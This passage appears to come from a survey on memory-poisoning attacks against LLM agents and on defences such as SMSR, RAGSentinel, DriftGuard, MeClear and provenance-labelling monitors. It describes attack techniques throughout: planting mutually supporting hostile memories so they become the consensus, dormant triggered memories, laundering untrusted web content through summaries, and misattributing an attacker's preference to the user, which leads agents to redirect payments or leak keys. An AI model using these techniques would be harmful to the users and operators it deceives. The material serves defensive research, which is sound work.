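A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, also compares several answers but has no proven bound. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reasons from each related memory separately, treats disagreement between the results as a sign of an attack, and stores a lesson from each attack it detects. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) adds that A-MemGuard scores how far each memory's line of reasoning diverges from the rest and drops the memories that diverge most.

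Sharma's comparison reports an attack success rate of 3.8% for A-MemGuard and 8.0% for SMSR, with one hostile memory and 450 trials each. If the trials were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so A-MemGuard, the uncertified defence, probably did better. Sharma calls the rates comparable because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but that is a poor test of a difference.

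However, the 3.8% comes from a simplified stand-in that produced one answer with the memories and one without, and used the answer without them if the two disagreed. Since the model knew nothing about the invented company, the answers disagreed whenever a memory supplied a policy, and the agent would presumably have ignored true memories as often as false ones. Sharma reports no accuracy on clean questions for this baseline. *MemForm* (2026) also tested an adaptation of A-MemGuard, which had to skip the consensus check whenever there was only one memory.

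Consensus also fails if the attacker supplies most of the relevant memories. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated A-MemGuard by adding hostile entries that supported one another until they became the consensus.

### From one answer to a lifetime of answers

SMSR's certificate is a budgeted bound, meaning that it depends on how many hostile memories the attacker adds. An attacker who adds one a week on the same subject raises the bound from 10.4% in the first week to 68.4% in the third and 94.7% in the fifth. Adding honest memories on that subject helps only if they match the question well enough to displace hostile ones from the 20 that the agent retrieves.

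Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates and keeping an audit log so that the operator can remove hostile entries later. A quota per user does little against an attacker who controls many accounts (a Sybil attack). Rejecting near-duplicates makes flooding harder, but it can also block corrections, which often look almost the same as the entries they correct. If the store contains "the limit is $50,000", the filter may reject the correction "the limit is $5,000".

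Changing the secret key limits how many hostile memories can accumulate, because it invalidates every earlier signature. Sharma recommends a change every 30 to 90 days. At one hostile memory a week, four or five could build up in 30 days, which puts the bound at 86–95%. A weekly change would limit this to one, but the agent would also forget everything it had learned more than a week ago. Re-signing the old memories with the new key would preserve the hostile ones too.

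The bound applies to each answer separately, so the risk grows with repeated queries even if only one stored memory is hostile. If each answer has a 10.4% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten independent answers is 67%. An attacker who needs the agent to make only one mistaken payment can keep asking, since each query draws new samples. The operator could reuse the same samples when a question recurs, but slightly rewording the question would probably get around that.

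Suppose an operator wants at most a 10% chance of any bad answer over 1,000 queries. Keeping the chance for each answer at 0.01% is enough, because the probabilities add up to at most 10%. With one hostile memory and five samples of five, this requires retrieving about 230 memories. A given honest memory would then appear in at least one of the five samples only about 10% of the time, so the guarantee would hold but the agent would make little use of its stored memories.

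### What a filter can tell from the text

Sharma also presents a theorem meant to show that filtering memories by their content cannot give a guarantee. It covers any fixed rule that uses a memory and a question to decide whether the agent may read that memory. It assumes that for any question, an attacker can write fluent text that the retrieval system will rank as relevant. Its conclusion is that some hostile memory always passes the filter.

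The claim that every filter lets some hostile memory through is false as stated. A filter that rejects everything blocks every hostile memory, and so does one that accepts only sentences the operator has approved. The proof shows at most that an attacker can write a relevant memory containing a false claim, not that a filter checking something other than relevance must accept it.

A weaker claim is true. A filter that uses only the text and the question can't keep every true memory and exclude every false one. Suppose two companies use the same filter, and the spending limit is $5,000 at the first and $50,000 at the second. Both filters receive the sentence "the limit is $50,000". If the filter accepts it, the first company stores a false memory, and if the filter rejects it, the second company loses a true one.

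*MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an agent stores a genuine summary of a hostile page as a memory, it looks like any other summary. The text alone doesn't reveal the hostile source, but a record of the summary's origin could.

The vote over random samples gives its guarantee without looking at content, and Sharma notes that the theorem doesn't apply to it. Sharma still concludes that a guarantee requires signing memories when the agent writes them. This doesn't follow, because both the true sentence and the false one can carry a valid signature. Signing is useful because it shuts out attackers who write directly to the database, which makes it more plausible that the number of hostile memories is small.

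The practical warning behind the theorem is sound. Sharma built a filter that checked entries for suspicious keywords, unusual text, and meanings that differed from the rest. False policies written in ordinary business language got past it and misled the agent in all 15 scenarios.

### RAGSentinel and the geometric median

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious documents before the model answers, so the model answers only once. A separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, processes the question alone and then with each document. The difference between the two vectors represents what that document contributes. RAGSentinel keeps the coordinates of these difference vectors that respond most, clips long vectors and subtracts their average to remove what they share. It then computes the geometric median and passes the model at most half of the documents,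 rounded up, choosing those that agree best with the median and with their nearest neighbours.

The paper's bound limits how far hostile documents can move the geometric median. If t of m retrieved documents are hostile, the median lies within

mΔ / (m − 2t)

of the average of the honest vectors, where Δ is the largest distance between any two honest ones. (Quan and colleagues write k for m and k′ for t.)

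The proof treats each document as pulling the median towards itself with a force of 1, and the forces balance at the median. Suppose the median is at a distance d from the honest average, with d greater than Δ. Each of the m − t honest documents pulls it back with a force of at least (d − Δ)/(d + Δ) in that direction, and the hostile ones resist with at most t in total. Balance therefore requires

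(m − t)(d − Δ) ≤ t(d + Δ)

and solving for d gives the bound.

The proof measures Δ over honest documents only, because otherwise an attacker could weaken the bound at will by placing a hostile document far from the rest. RAGSentinel still uses all the documents, including hostile ones, to choose coordinates, set the clipping threshold and compute the average. But subtracting the same average from two vectors doesn't change the distance between them, and dropping coordinates or clipping both at the same threshold can't increase it. An attacker can therefore affect how much these steps reduce Δ but can't raise it above the largest distance between the original honest vectors.

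The subtraction causes a more serious problem elsewhere in the guarantee. RAGSentinel compares documents by the angle of their vectors as seen from zero, so the honest average must not be too close to zero. The theorem requires its distance from zero to exceed the largest possible shift of the median. But subtracting the average of all documents moves the honest average close to zero if there are few hostile ones. If the honest and hostile averages are a distance D apart, the honest one ends up only tD/m from zero. The theorem therefore applies only if

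D > m²Δ / (t(m − 2t))

For ten documents, this gives the following distances.

| Hostile documents out of 10 | Largest shift of the median | Separation the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25Δ | 12.5Δ |
| 2 | 1.67Δ | 8.3Δ |
| 3 | 2.5Δ | 8.3Δ |
| 4 | 5Δ | 12.5Δ |

The theorem applies only if hostile documents are, on average, more than eight times as far from the honest average as any two honest documents are from each other, and its other conditions can require more. A plausible false document is unlikely to be that far away, and if it isn't, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch it.

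Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel with three language models, three kinds of attack and 100 questions from each of three collections. With one hostile document out of ten, attacks still succeeded in only 3–11% of cases, compared with 24–65% without a defence. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection. Attackers who knew the algorithm but had no access to the encoder raised the success rate only slightly, to 11% in one example. Quan and colleagues leave open what an attacker who can query the encoder could do. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so an attacker who guesses that it is in use could run it too.

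With two hostile documents, the success rate stayed below 14%. With four hostile documents out of ten, the agent gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though most of the documents were honest.

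## Measuring and removing the influence of single memories

The votes in the previous section limit what a hostile memory can do without identifying which memory is hostile. An operator could instead measure how each memory changes the agent's behaviour and remove the harmful ones. Researchers measure this with a cruder version of the influence function: they remove one whole memory, run the task again and see what changes.

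### Rerunning a task without one memory

Leave-one-out testing removes one memory, keeps everything else unchanged, and counts that memory as harmful if the agent's response moves away from the attacker's goal. Gao and colleagues used it to look for entries that work only in combination. *MemAudit* (2026) uses a similar test after something has gone wrong. It ranks all memories by combining each one's measured effect with a score for how poorly it fits with the rest of the store, then removes the worst ones. That score assumes that hostile memories stand out, so a group of hostile entries that support one another could receive low scores.

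The test takes a lot of computation because each retrieved memory needs its own rerun, which repeats the rest of the task, including its tool calls. If an agent retrieves four memories at each of ten steps, testing them all takes 40 partial reruns. The tools also have to run in a copy of the environment so that reruns don't repeat real actions, such as paying an invoice.

Estimating the effect from a derivative, as the influence function does, takes less computation. Danig (2026), in *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems*, proves that the estimate's error grows at most with the square of the change's size if the model responds smoothly. But a single recalled policy can flip a recommendation from "approve" to "decline", and then the estimate may be badly wrong. The paper reports no measurements, so it's unclear how often a real memory is a small enough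 change for the bound to be useful.

Another option is to judge each memory's effect from a recording of the original run. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) did this for 8,000 runs of coding agents and found that most of the memories the agents received were irrelevant. The agents ignored 51–80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. Using recordings avoids reruns, but they don't show what would have happened without the memory.

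### DriftGuard

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the reruns in advance and train a model to predict their results. For each retrieved memory, they restore the agent to the moment before it acts and continue the task twice, once with the original memory and once with a version that a language model has rewritten to remove suspicious instructions. The rewritten version keeps the useful facts, so a helpful memory shouldn't count as harmful just because the agent needs it.

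They then record whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or rescued a failed task. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each outcome. This reduces noise but hides memories that only occasionally cause harm. If a memory causes an attack in 20% of runs and the rewrite always prevents it, the majority result shows the effect only about 10% of the time.

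A seven-billion-parameter model learns to predict the four results, given the task, the agent's history and the retrieved memories. In use, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four predicted probabilities as the memory's risk and rewrites the memory if it exceeds a threshold.

Pan and colleagues compared DriftGuard with three large language models that ranked the same memories by risk, with and without worked examples. Claude Opus 5 with examples was the best of the language models. The table shows how many of the harmful memories each method found when allowed to falsely flag 10% of the harmless ones, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The last column is calculated from the others.

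| Test collection | Harmful share of memories | Found by Claude Opus 5 | Found by DriftGuard | DriftGuard alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

DriftGuard is clearly better than the alternatives, but on MPBench it misses almost half of the harmful memories, and four out of five of its alarms are false. If only one memory in 1,000 were harmful, as might be the case in a real store, and DriftGuard flagged the same shares of harmful and harmless memories, about one alarm in 180 would be correct.

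DriftGuard did much better as a live defence than these figures suggest. Across three other benchmarks and three kinds of attack, attacks succeeded in 20–77% of cases without a defence, 7–14% with an adapted A-MemGuard and 3–6% with DriftGuard. The comparison also included a version of SMSR that drops memories whose removal changes the agent's action, instead of using Sharma's vote. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, while direct reruns took about 20 times as long.

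The very low thresholds are probably part of the explanation. DriftGuard rewrote any memory with a predicted risk above 3–9%, depending on the benchmark. A low threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, though a false alarm only means that the agent reads a rewritten version of a harmless memory. The agents completed more tasks with DriftGuard than without it, but their performance collapsed when the threshold was so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything.

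Pan and colleagues set each threshold on data from the same benchmark and didn't test attacks adapted to the detector. They acknowledge that rewriting isn't guaranteed to be safe against new attacks, and that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories.

### Two memories that hide each other

Suppose an agent has two memories, A and B, that give the same false bank account for a supplier. The agent pays the attacker if it has at least one of these memories, and the supplier if it has neither. A correct payment scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

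Removing either memory leaves the score at 0, so leave-one-out gives both an influence of zero, as with the redundant entries in the section on memory attacks. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens whenever two or more memories can each cause the full harm alone.

Their remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Imagine adding the memories to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the score changes as each arrives. A memory's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

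ψᵢ = average of [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

where v is the score for a set of memories and Pᵢ is the set that arrived before memory i. For the two false bank details, there are only two orders to consider.

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Each memory gets half of the harm. With r copies of the same claim, each gets 1/r of it.

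Shapley values also detect the harder case from that section, where two remarks work only together and there are two copies of each. The four values must add up to the total harm of −1, so by symmetry each is −1/4.

A Shapley value doesn't show how the memories interact, though. If A and B do harm only in combination, whichever is added second causes the whole drop, so each again averages −1/2. The operator then needs to remove only one of them, but with two copies has to remove both.

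The proof assumes that the harm is the same size whatever else is in the context. Suppose the agent can pay the right account only if it also reads an honest memory, G. A false memory then does harm only if it is added after G and before the other false memory. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each false memory scores −1/6 instead of −1/2. With four false copies and G, each copy scores only −1/20. An attacker who fills most of the retrieved context with false copies therefore makes each one look less harmful.

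### How MeClear estimates and clears

The number of possible orders grows very quickly, so MeClear samples 16 of them and averages the changes. It treats a memory as harmful if its estimated value is below −0.05. In the example with four copies, each copy's true value is exactly −0.05, so MeClear wouldn't flag any of them even if its estimates were perfect.

The paper includes a guarantee for this sampling. With K memories and L sampled orders, the chance that any estimate is off by x or more is at most

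2K · e^(−Lx²/2)

For five memories and 16 orders, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that every estimate is within 0.81 of the exact value. Getting within 0.05 would take about 4,200 orders. The bound also covers only the error from sampling orders and assumes the measured score for each set of memories is correct. The evidence for MeClear with 16 orders therefore comes from its tests.

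With five memories, an operator could calculate the Shapley values exactly instead of sampling. There are 32 subsets, and 16 random orders already cover about 28 of them, leaving about four to run. With 20 memories there are about a million subsets, and sampling becomes unavoidable.

With the estimates, MeClear tries removing the memory with the most negative value, then the two most negative, and so on, rerunning the task each time. A removal qualifies only if the score rises and the agent passes a separate check that it has completed the task. MeClear chooses the qualifying removal with the largest gain, breaking ties by choosing the one that removes the fewest memories. If none qualifies, it changes nothing. The removal applies only to the current query, and the memories stay in the store because a memory that misleads the agent on one question may be useful for another.

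Yang and colleagues tested this on 745 cases built from long conversations, in which they had inserted one or two wrong memories. The agent retrieved five memories for each question. The table shows how often it answered correctly after the removal.

| How the wrong memories worked | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong memory | 375 | 87% | 90% |
| Two, either sufficient | 285 | 6% | 68% |
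| Two, harmful only together | 85 | about 92% | 92% |

The paper doesn't state leave-one-out's rate for the last row, but it follows from the method's overall rate of 56.8%. The middle row confirms the theorem, though Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which each memory caused the error by itself, so leave-one-out was bound to do badly. MeClear still failed in almost a third of those cases. ContextCite, an older method that fits a simple model to the results of random removals, did about as well as MeClear overall (81.5% against 82.3%). Removing several memories at once seems to matter most.

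The inserted memories were errors, not attacks designed to evade MeClear. The method also has to score each answer for correctness. This can be done in an audit if someone knows which account the agent should have paid. But if the agent had that information before paying, it wouldn't need to examine its memories.

### What a retrieval log cannot determine

An agent could avoid reruns if it could calculate each memory's value from a log of which memories it retrieved for each task and whether it succeeded. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that this is impossible if the agent always retrieves the same number of memories, however long the log is.

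The reason is algebraic. Suppose there are four memories, A, B, C and D, and the agent always retrieves two. Its success rate is a baseline, the rate with no memories, plus the values of the two it retrieves. Over many tasks, the logged success rate is 80% for any two of A, B and C, and 40% for any pair that includes D. All three explanations below fit these rates exactly.

| | Baseline | A, B and C (each) | D |
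|---|---|---|---|
| D is harmful | 60% | +10 | −30 |
| D has no effect | 0% | +40 | 0 |
| All four are harmful | 100% | −10 | −50 |

Adding any amount to every memory's value and subtracting twice that amount from the baseline leaves each prediction the same. More tasks that retrieve two memories therefore can't show which of the three explanations is right. Tasks that retrieve only memory A could, because the explanations predict success rates of 70%, 40% and 90% for them, but the agent would need enough of these tasks to average out chance.

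The log does determine the differences between memories. D is 40 points worse than the others in every explanation that fits the log, so an operator can at least conclude that replacing D with one of them would help. This is often the decision that matters, because an agent that always retrieves two memories will retrieve another one if D is removed.

If two memories always appear together, the log determines only their combined value, not even the difference between them. An attacker might exploit this by writing a hostile memory that the agent retrieves in the same situations as a legitimate one, so that the log can't show which of the two caused the damage. Two copies of the same text would probably also appear together.

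Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, and none determined the value of any memory. Most also give each question its own set of memories, and asking a question once can determine the value of at most one memory in that set.

Behnam's method, LEDGER, first identifies which values can be determined from the log. It estimates those with a confidence interval and reports the others as undetermined. It treats memories that always appear together as a single unit. To make future logs more informative, it varies how many memories the agent retrieves and reserves about 40% of the retrieval slots for relevant memories that the agent has rarely retrieved. Varying the number alone achieved almost nothing, because each larger set contained the smaller ones.

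On one collection of questions, LEDGER's retrieval raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On another collection, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. But the 79.7% came from a log of 300 questions asked 24 times each, which is large for a store of 2,971 memories.

LEDGER's real-data results also depend on the assumption that the values of memories add up, which doesn't hold for the two false bank details. Allowing for interactions between pairs would require estimating about 4.4 million numbers from 7,200 tasks. And because the agent chooses memories to suit the question, a memory that it retrieves mainly for hard questions can look harmful. A new memory's value can't be determined until the agent has used it alongside varied other memories. LEDGER gives priority to rarely retrieved memories, so it would even prioritize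 a newly planted one if it looked relevant.

### Queries and memories yet to come

Even a perfect measurement of influence applies only to one query and the memories in the store at that moment. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested hostile memories that lie unused until a suitable request arrives. In one group of tests, these memories changed the agent's behaviour in 41–74% of cases when the later query was related to them, and in at most 1% when it wasn't. An auditor who tried only unrelated queries would therefore find almost no influence. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes exposing such memories by probing the store with weak versions of the requests that trigger them, which works only if the probes are close enough to the real triggers.

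A later memory can also change the influence of one already stored. If two remarks do harm only in combination and the agent has stored just one, that remark is harmless for now on every possible query. Leave-one-out and Shapley values would both correctly give it zero influence, but it would become dangerous once the second was stored.

Removing an entry may not remove its effects, because any copies the agent has made of it, like those Yang and colleagues found with MemoryDojo, stay in the store. As Danig points out, removing a memory also can't recall an e-mail the agent has already sent.

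### How fast and how accurate detection must be

Estimating the influence of each memory does not by itself limit how far an attacker can move the agent's stored state. The estimates can help limit it if the operator finds and deletes hostile memories faster than new ones accumulate.

Suppose one hostile entry reaches the store each day, and a daily check finds and deletes each hostile entry with probability p, independently of earlier checks. Suppose also that each entry that survives a check leads the agent to write c copies before the next one. Just before a check, the average number of hostile entries N then settles where

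N = 1 + (1 + c)(1 − p)N

which gives

N = 1 / (1 − (1 + c)(1 − p))

This holds only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Otherwise, the entries multiply faster than the checks remove them.

| Chance of catching an entry at each check | Average number without copying | Average number with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 3.3 | no limit |

The delay between checks matters much more when entries copy themselves. Without copying, checking weekly instead of daily makes the average number of entries about seven times larger. If copying increases their number by half each day, they multiply by 17 between weekly checks, and each check has to catch more than 94% of them to prevent unlimited growth.

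The weakest assumption here is that repeated checks are independent. A detector that misses a memory today may well miss the same text tomorrow, and a leave-one-out test will miss a redundant pair every time. If even 10% of hostile entries always escape, about 37 of them accumulate in a year, and their number has no upper bound. Deleting every entry after a fixed time would restore the bound, but the agent would also lose its legitimate memories.

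False alarms also limit how often the operator can check. If a daily check wrongly deletes a random 10% of the remaining honest memories, only 4% are left after a month. Keeping 95% for a year would require a daily false-alarm rate of about one in 7,000. Existing detectors give far more false alarms than that. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that flags an attack whenever an agent looks something up in memory and then sends data out. The rule gave false alarms in 25–58% of harmless cases, because ordinary tasks often follow the same pattern. It also works only if the agent's memory lookups are logged.

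DriftGuard and MeClear change what the agent reads for one query, which makes false alarms much less harmful. But the hostile memory stays in the store and can affect the next query. If the detector has an independent 55% chance of catching it on each query, the memory has a 99.7% chance of getting through at least once in ten queries.

How long an operator can wait to find a hostile memory depends on how much damage each use of it does. If the memory makes an agent recommend a slightly worse product, finding it after 20 recommendations may be good enough. If it redirects a payment, the operator has to check before the first payment, which rules out methods like MemAudit that start from observed harm.

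Detection could be most useful alongside a budgeted bound. For example, SMSR's vote protects much better against one hostile memory than against three, and regular deletion could keep the number near one. The operator would still have to limit how quickly hostile entries can arrive, because an attacker who adds 20 just after a check can use them until the next check.

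## Deciding by origin what a memory may affect

The defences so far try to limit how much hostile input can influence an agent. Another approach limits which actions it can influence. The agent may use a memory that came from a web page in an answer, but that memory must have no influence on who receives a payment, how a setting changes or where a file goes.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, builds a defence called TMA-NM on this idea. A monitor outside the language model labels each memory with its origin when the agent stores it. The label depends on the channel through which the content arrived, never on its wording. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action. Outside content can't, and neither can a note the agent based on it. (SMSR's signatures don't distinguish between these origins.)

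### How content loses its origin

Louck describes three ways in which untrusted content can come to look trustworthy, and calls this laundering:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words. The note reads like the agent's own, and the link back to the page may be gone.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. For example, a company's ticket system may be trusted even though any customer can open a ticket.
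- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that independent sources seem to agree.

In TMA-NM, a summary inherits the least trusted label among its sources, and a tool's output does the same if any of its inputs were untrusted. Repeated untrusted claims never count as corroboration.

Summaries very often lose the origin of the content they condense. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had small open models condense outside content from office, banking and travel tasks into memories, without telling them to keep track of sources. In 96–100% of hostile cases, the memory presented the content as the user's history, an established workflow or something already confirmed. With one model, 99% of the memories had lost their origin, but only 8% led to the attacker's action. The rest could still do harm later, because the record that would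 have limited what they could affect was gone.

Asking the models to mention sources in the text of the memory was not enough to stop the attacks. In two tests with invented tasks, 97% and 100% of attacks still succeeded when nothing enforced the distinction between sources.

### An attacker's preference stored as the user's own

A memory system can also confuse two people who are both called "user". Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is it my preference?* on a simulated platform where agents share tips. The attacker's agent recommends a tool and quotes a conversation in which its own user says they prefer it. Everything in the post can be true, but when another agent reads it, the reading agent's memory system often takes "user" to mean the person that agent serves.

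The table shows how three memory systems stored the attacker's preference.

| Memory system | As the user's own | As the user's own, but mentioning the attacker | Correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| A-MEM | 75.7% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| Hindsight | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Across five memory systems and six models, the agents then chose the attacker's tool for an average of 92% of requests, although they had ten similar tools to choose from. In a second version of the attack, they also passed private information, such as an e-mail address or a password-like key, to the tool in 70% of cases. Where researchers could compare entries, those with the correct owner led to the attacker's tool only about 9% of the time.

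The platform had attached the publisher's name to every post, and the name stayed attached during storage and retrieval. So correct labels are not enough if the model can misread them. Bu and colleagues also tried a reminder that quoted words like "user" referred to someone else. With one model, this reduced the attack's average success rate from 94% to 32%, but the rate was still 55% on Mem0 and 57% on another system, MemOS.

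Bu and colleagues write that existing provenance defences don't cover this failure, but they didn't test one that enforces its labels. TMA-NM would treat the whole post as untrusted, no matter whom "user" referred to. It should therefore stop the agent from sending the key, provided the operator counts that as a consequential action. Most operators wouldn't count the choice of a weather service, so the attacker could probably still control that choice.

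### From a web page to a payment

Suppose an agent reads a web page that falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank account from A to B. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice.

| Step | Without origin labels | With TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | The text enters the conversation | The monitor labels the text untrusted |
| The agent writes a note | "The supplier now uses account B" | The same note, which inherits the untrusted label |
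| The user asks for the payment | The agent retrieves the note | The agent retrieves the note |
| The agent proposes paying account B | The payment goes through | The monitor traces account B to an untrusted note and finds no trusted source for it |
| Result | The attacker has the money | No payment, unless the user approves account B |

The monitor allows an action only if its critical value (here, the account) doesn't come from untrusted memory, if at least two independent trusted sources give the same value, or if the user approves that particular action. An approval works once and covers only the tool, account and amount that the user saw, so an attacker can't reuse it or swap the account after the user has agreed.

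Once both the company's supplier register and the bank confirm that the supplier really has changed banks, the agent can pay account B without asking. If only the register has the new account, the agent has to ask.

### The three theorems

Louck's first theorem is that a defence can't be secure if it relies on a memory's wording, or on derivation links that the attacker can erase. Two notes can have the same text and no links, even if one is based on the user's words and the other on a hostile page. A defence that checks only text and links must treat them alike, so if it lets the first cause a payment, it also lets the second cause one.

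Like Sharma's theorem about filters, this theorem is too strong as worded, because a defence that refuses every action is secure. It also doesn't rule out derivation records in general, since TMA-NM itself needs a record that the note came from the page. The monitor must keep this record, and the attacker must be unable to change it.

The second theorem is that the system must fix a memory's origin when it writes that memory. Louck shows this by switching off the labels in a formal model and finding a sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden action. The result covers only that model, but it fits the point in *MemLineage* that a summary's text doesn't reveal its source.

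According to the third theorem, fixed origins are sufficient if untrusted content can gain authority only when two independent trusted sources corroborate it or the user gives fresh approval. The corroboration is Sybil-resistant because untrusted sources don't count toward it, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts.

The proof shows that no step can break the rule if it held before:

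- Writing a memory fills an empty slot and doesn't touch earlier actions.
- Rephrasing changes the text and links, which the monitor ignores when it decides.
- Promotion requires two independent trusted sources.
- An action goes ahead only if the monitor has just checked it against the rule.

The rule holds at the start, when there are no memories, so it always holds.

Louck wrote the model in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program checked all 3,270 states that a system with three memory slots and up to two sessions can reach, and found no violation. Another check took every state that satisfies the rule and some bookkeeping conditions, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that any single step from one of them leads to a state that also satisfies the rule and those conditions. Louck argues by hand that the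 result extends to any number of memories and sessions.

Under the proof's assumptions, the bound on forbidden actions is zero, however long the attacker waits. But the model defines rephrasing as leaving the origin label unchanged. The proof therefore assumes correct labels and doesn't show that a real monitor can keep them correct.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar defence of their own with wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were missing, no attack succeeded because the system treated unlabelled content as untrusted. However, it completed only 81% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 9% of attacks succeeded.

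Labels can also mislead when they are correct. If a user writes "pay the deposit" and then "wait until Friday", and the agent's summary omits the second message, the first is still a genuine user instruction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that labelling origins doesn't by itself stop user messages from being omitted, reordered or repeated, and its own check requires the complete sequence.

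### Benchmark results

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight language models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through and how often the agent could carry out legitimate actions without asking the user.

| Defence decides by | Direct attack | Attack with lost origin | Legitimate, two trusted sources | Legitimate, outside source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
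| Nothing (no defence) | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Wording | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Permissions, with memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed origin (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence. Leaving a hostile memory unused for up to eight sessions made no difference.

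The zeros are less surprising than they look because the monitor in the main test had correct labels, so an attack could succeed only through a bug. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the permission systems. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tested version trusted everything in memory, so its failure doesn't extend to every system of that type.

Judging memories by their wording seems to be unreliable more generally. Louck varied how suspicious a memory had to look before the agent refused to act on it. At settings that let every legitimate action through, at least 26% of the attacks succeeded, and stopping all the attacks required blocking all legitimate actions too.

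Louck reports that TMA-NM does not reduce utility, but this result depends on the last column of the table. A legitimate action that relies only on an outside source never goes through without the user's involvement. Louck does not establish how often two trusted sources would exist in practice.

### The cost in questions to the user

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured this cost with a simulated office assistant that ran for 60 sessions. Six models each faced 150 planted items. In one condition the models only saw the origin labels, and in another the software also enforced them. Separate runs with no attacker measured how many requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

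| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels shown | Attacks: labels enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Completed alone: labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
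| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

With enforcement, every model completed 86% of the 105 requests without asking the user. The other 15 each depended on a legitimate fact that came only from outside, such as a supplier's account number, and required one exchange with the user before the assistant could act on it. The assistant stores each answer as the user's own statement, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of payments.

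Four of the models mostly obeyed the labels without enforcement, but this made them ask the user more often. When the assistant tidied its memory, it merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, and the merged entry became untrusted. 55 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 questions in this condition were about something the user had already answered. The enforced version never merges entries with different levels of trust.

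Enforcement moves the risk to the person who approves requests. All the successful attacks on Llama under enforcement went through the simulated user, who approved 10% of bad requests. When the simulated user approved half of them, 15% of the planted items succeeded. If a user has an independent 10% chance of approving each bad request, an attacker who can trigger 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved, so enforcement only slows the attacker. The tests used simple planted texts and involved no real people.

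Asking the user less often weakens each approval. In PerMIT, once a user has approved a value for a particular tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool indefinitely. Each approval covers a single value, not a combination, so an account approved for a small refund could later receive an amount that the user approved for someone else.

### Removing a bad source and its descendants

Origin records also help after an attack has succeeded. If each memory lists the inputs and earlier memories it came from, an operator who discovers a hostile web page can find and delete every note based on it, every summary based on those notes, and so on.

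But deleting all the descendants of a bad source also removes honest information. In a test in Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay*, an agent read a hostile travel document and stored both a poisoned instruction and a correct fact about meal allowances. Uyar's method removes the descendants, then repeats the affected writing steps without the bad input, which restores the correct fact.

Uyar compared selective replay with simpler methods on eight series of tasks. All the recovery methods stopped the obvious attacks. Deleting the bad entries or wiping the memory left the agent unable to answer any of the later questions that relied on honest memories. Selective replay preserved 75% of those answers, as did going back to a point before the attack and redoing everything since. Without any recovery, there were eight calls to the language model. Selective replay added one call, and redoing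 everything added nine.

Uyar proves that the repaired memory no longer depends on the bad sources if four conditions hold:

- All influence between sessions passes through recorded memories.
- The derivation records are complete.
- The operator has identified every bad source.
- Repeating a step with the same inputs gives the same result.

Selective replay had no benefit for an agent that keeps one running summary. Each new summary includes the previous one, so everything after the hostile input derives from it, and the method had to redo all the later steps. The detector that returns to a saved safe state has a similar problem when it raises too many false alarms.

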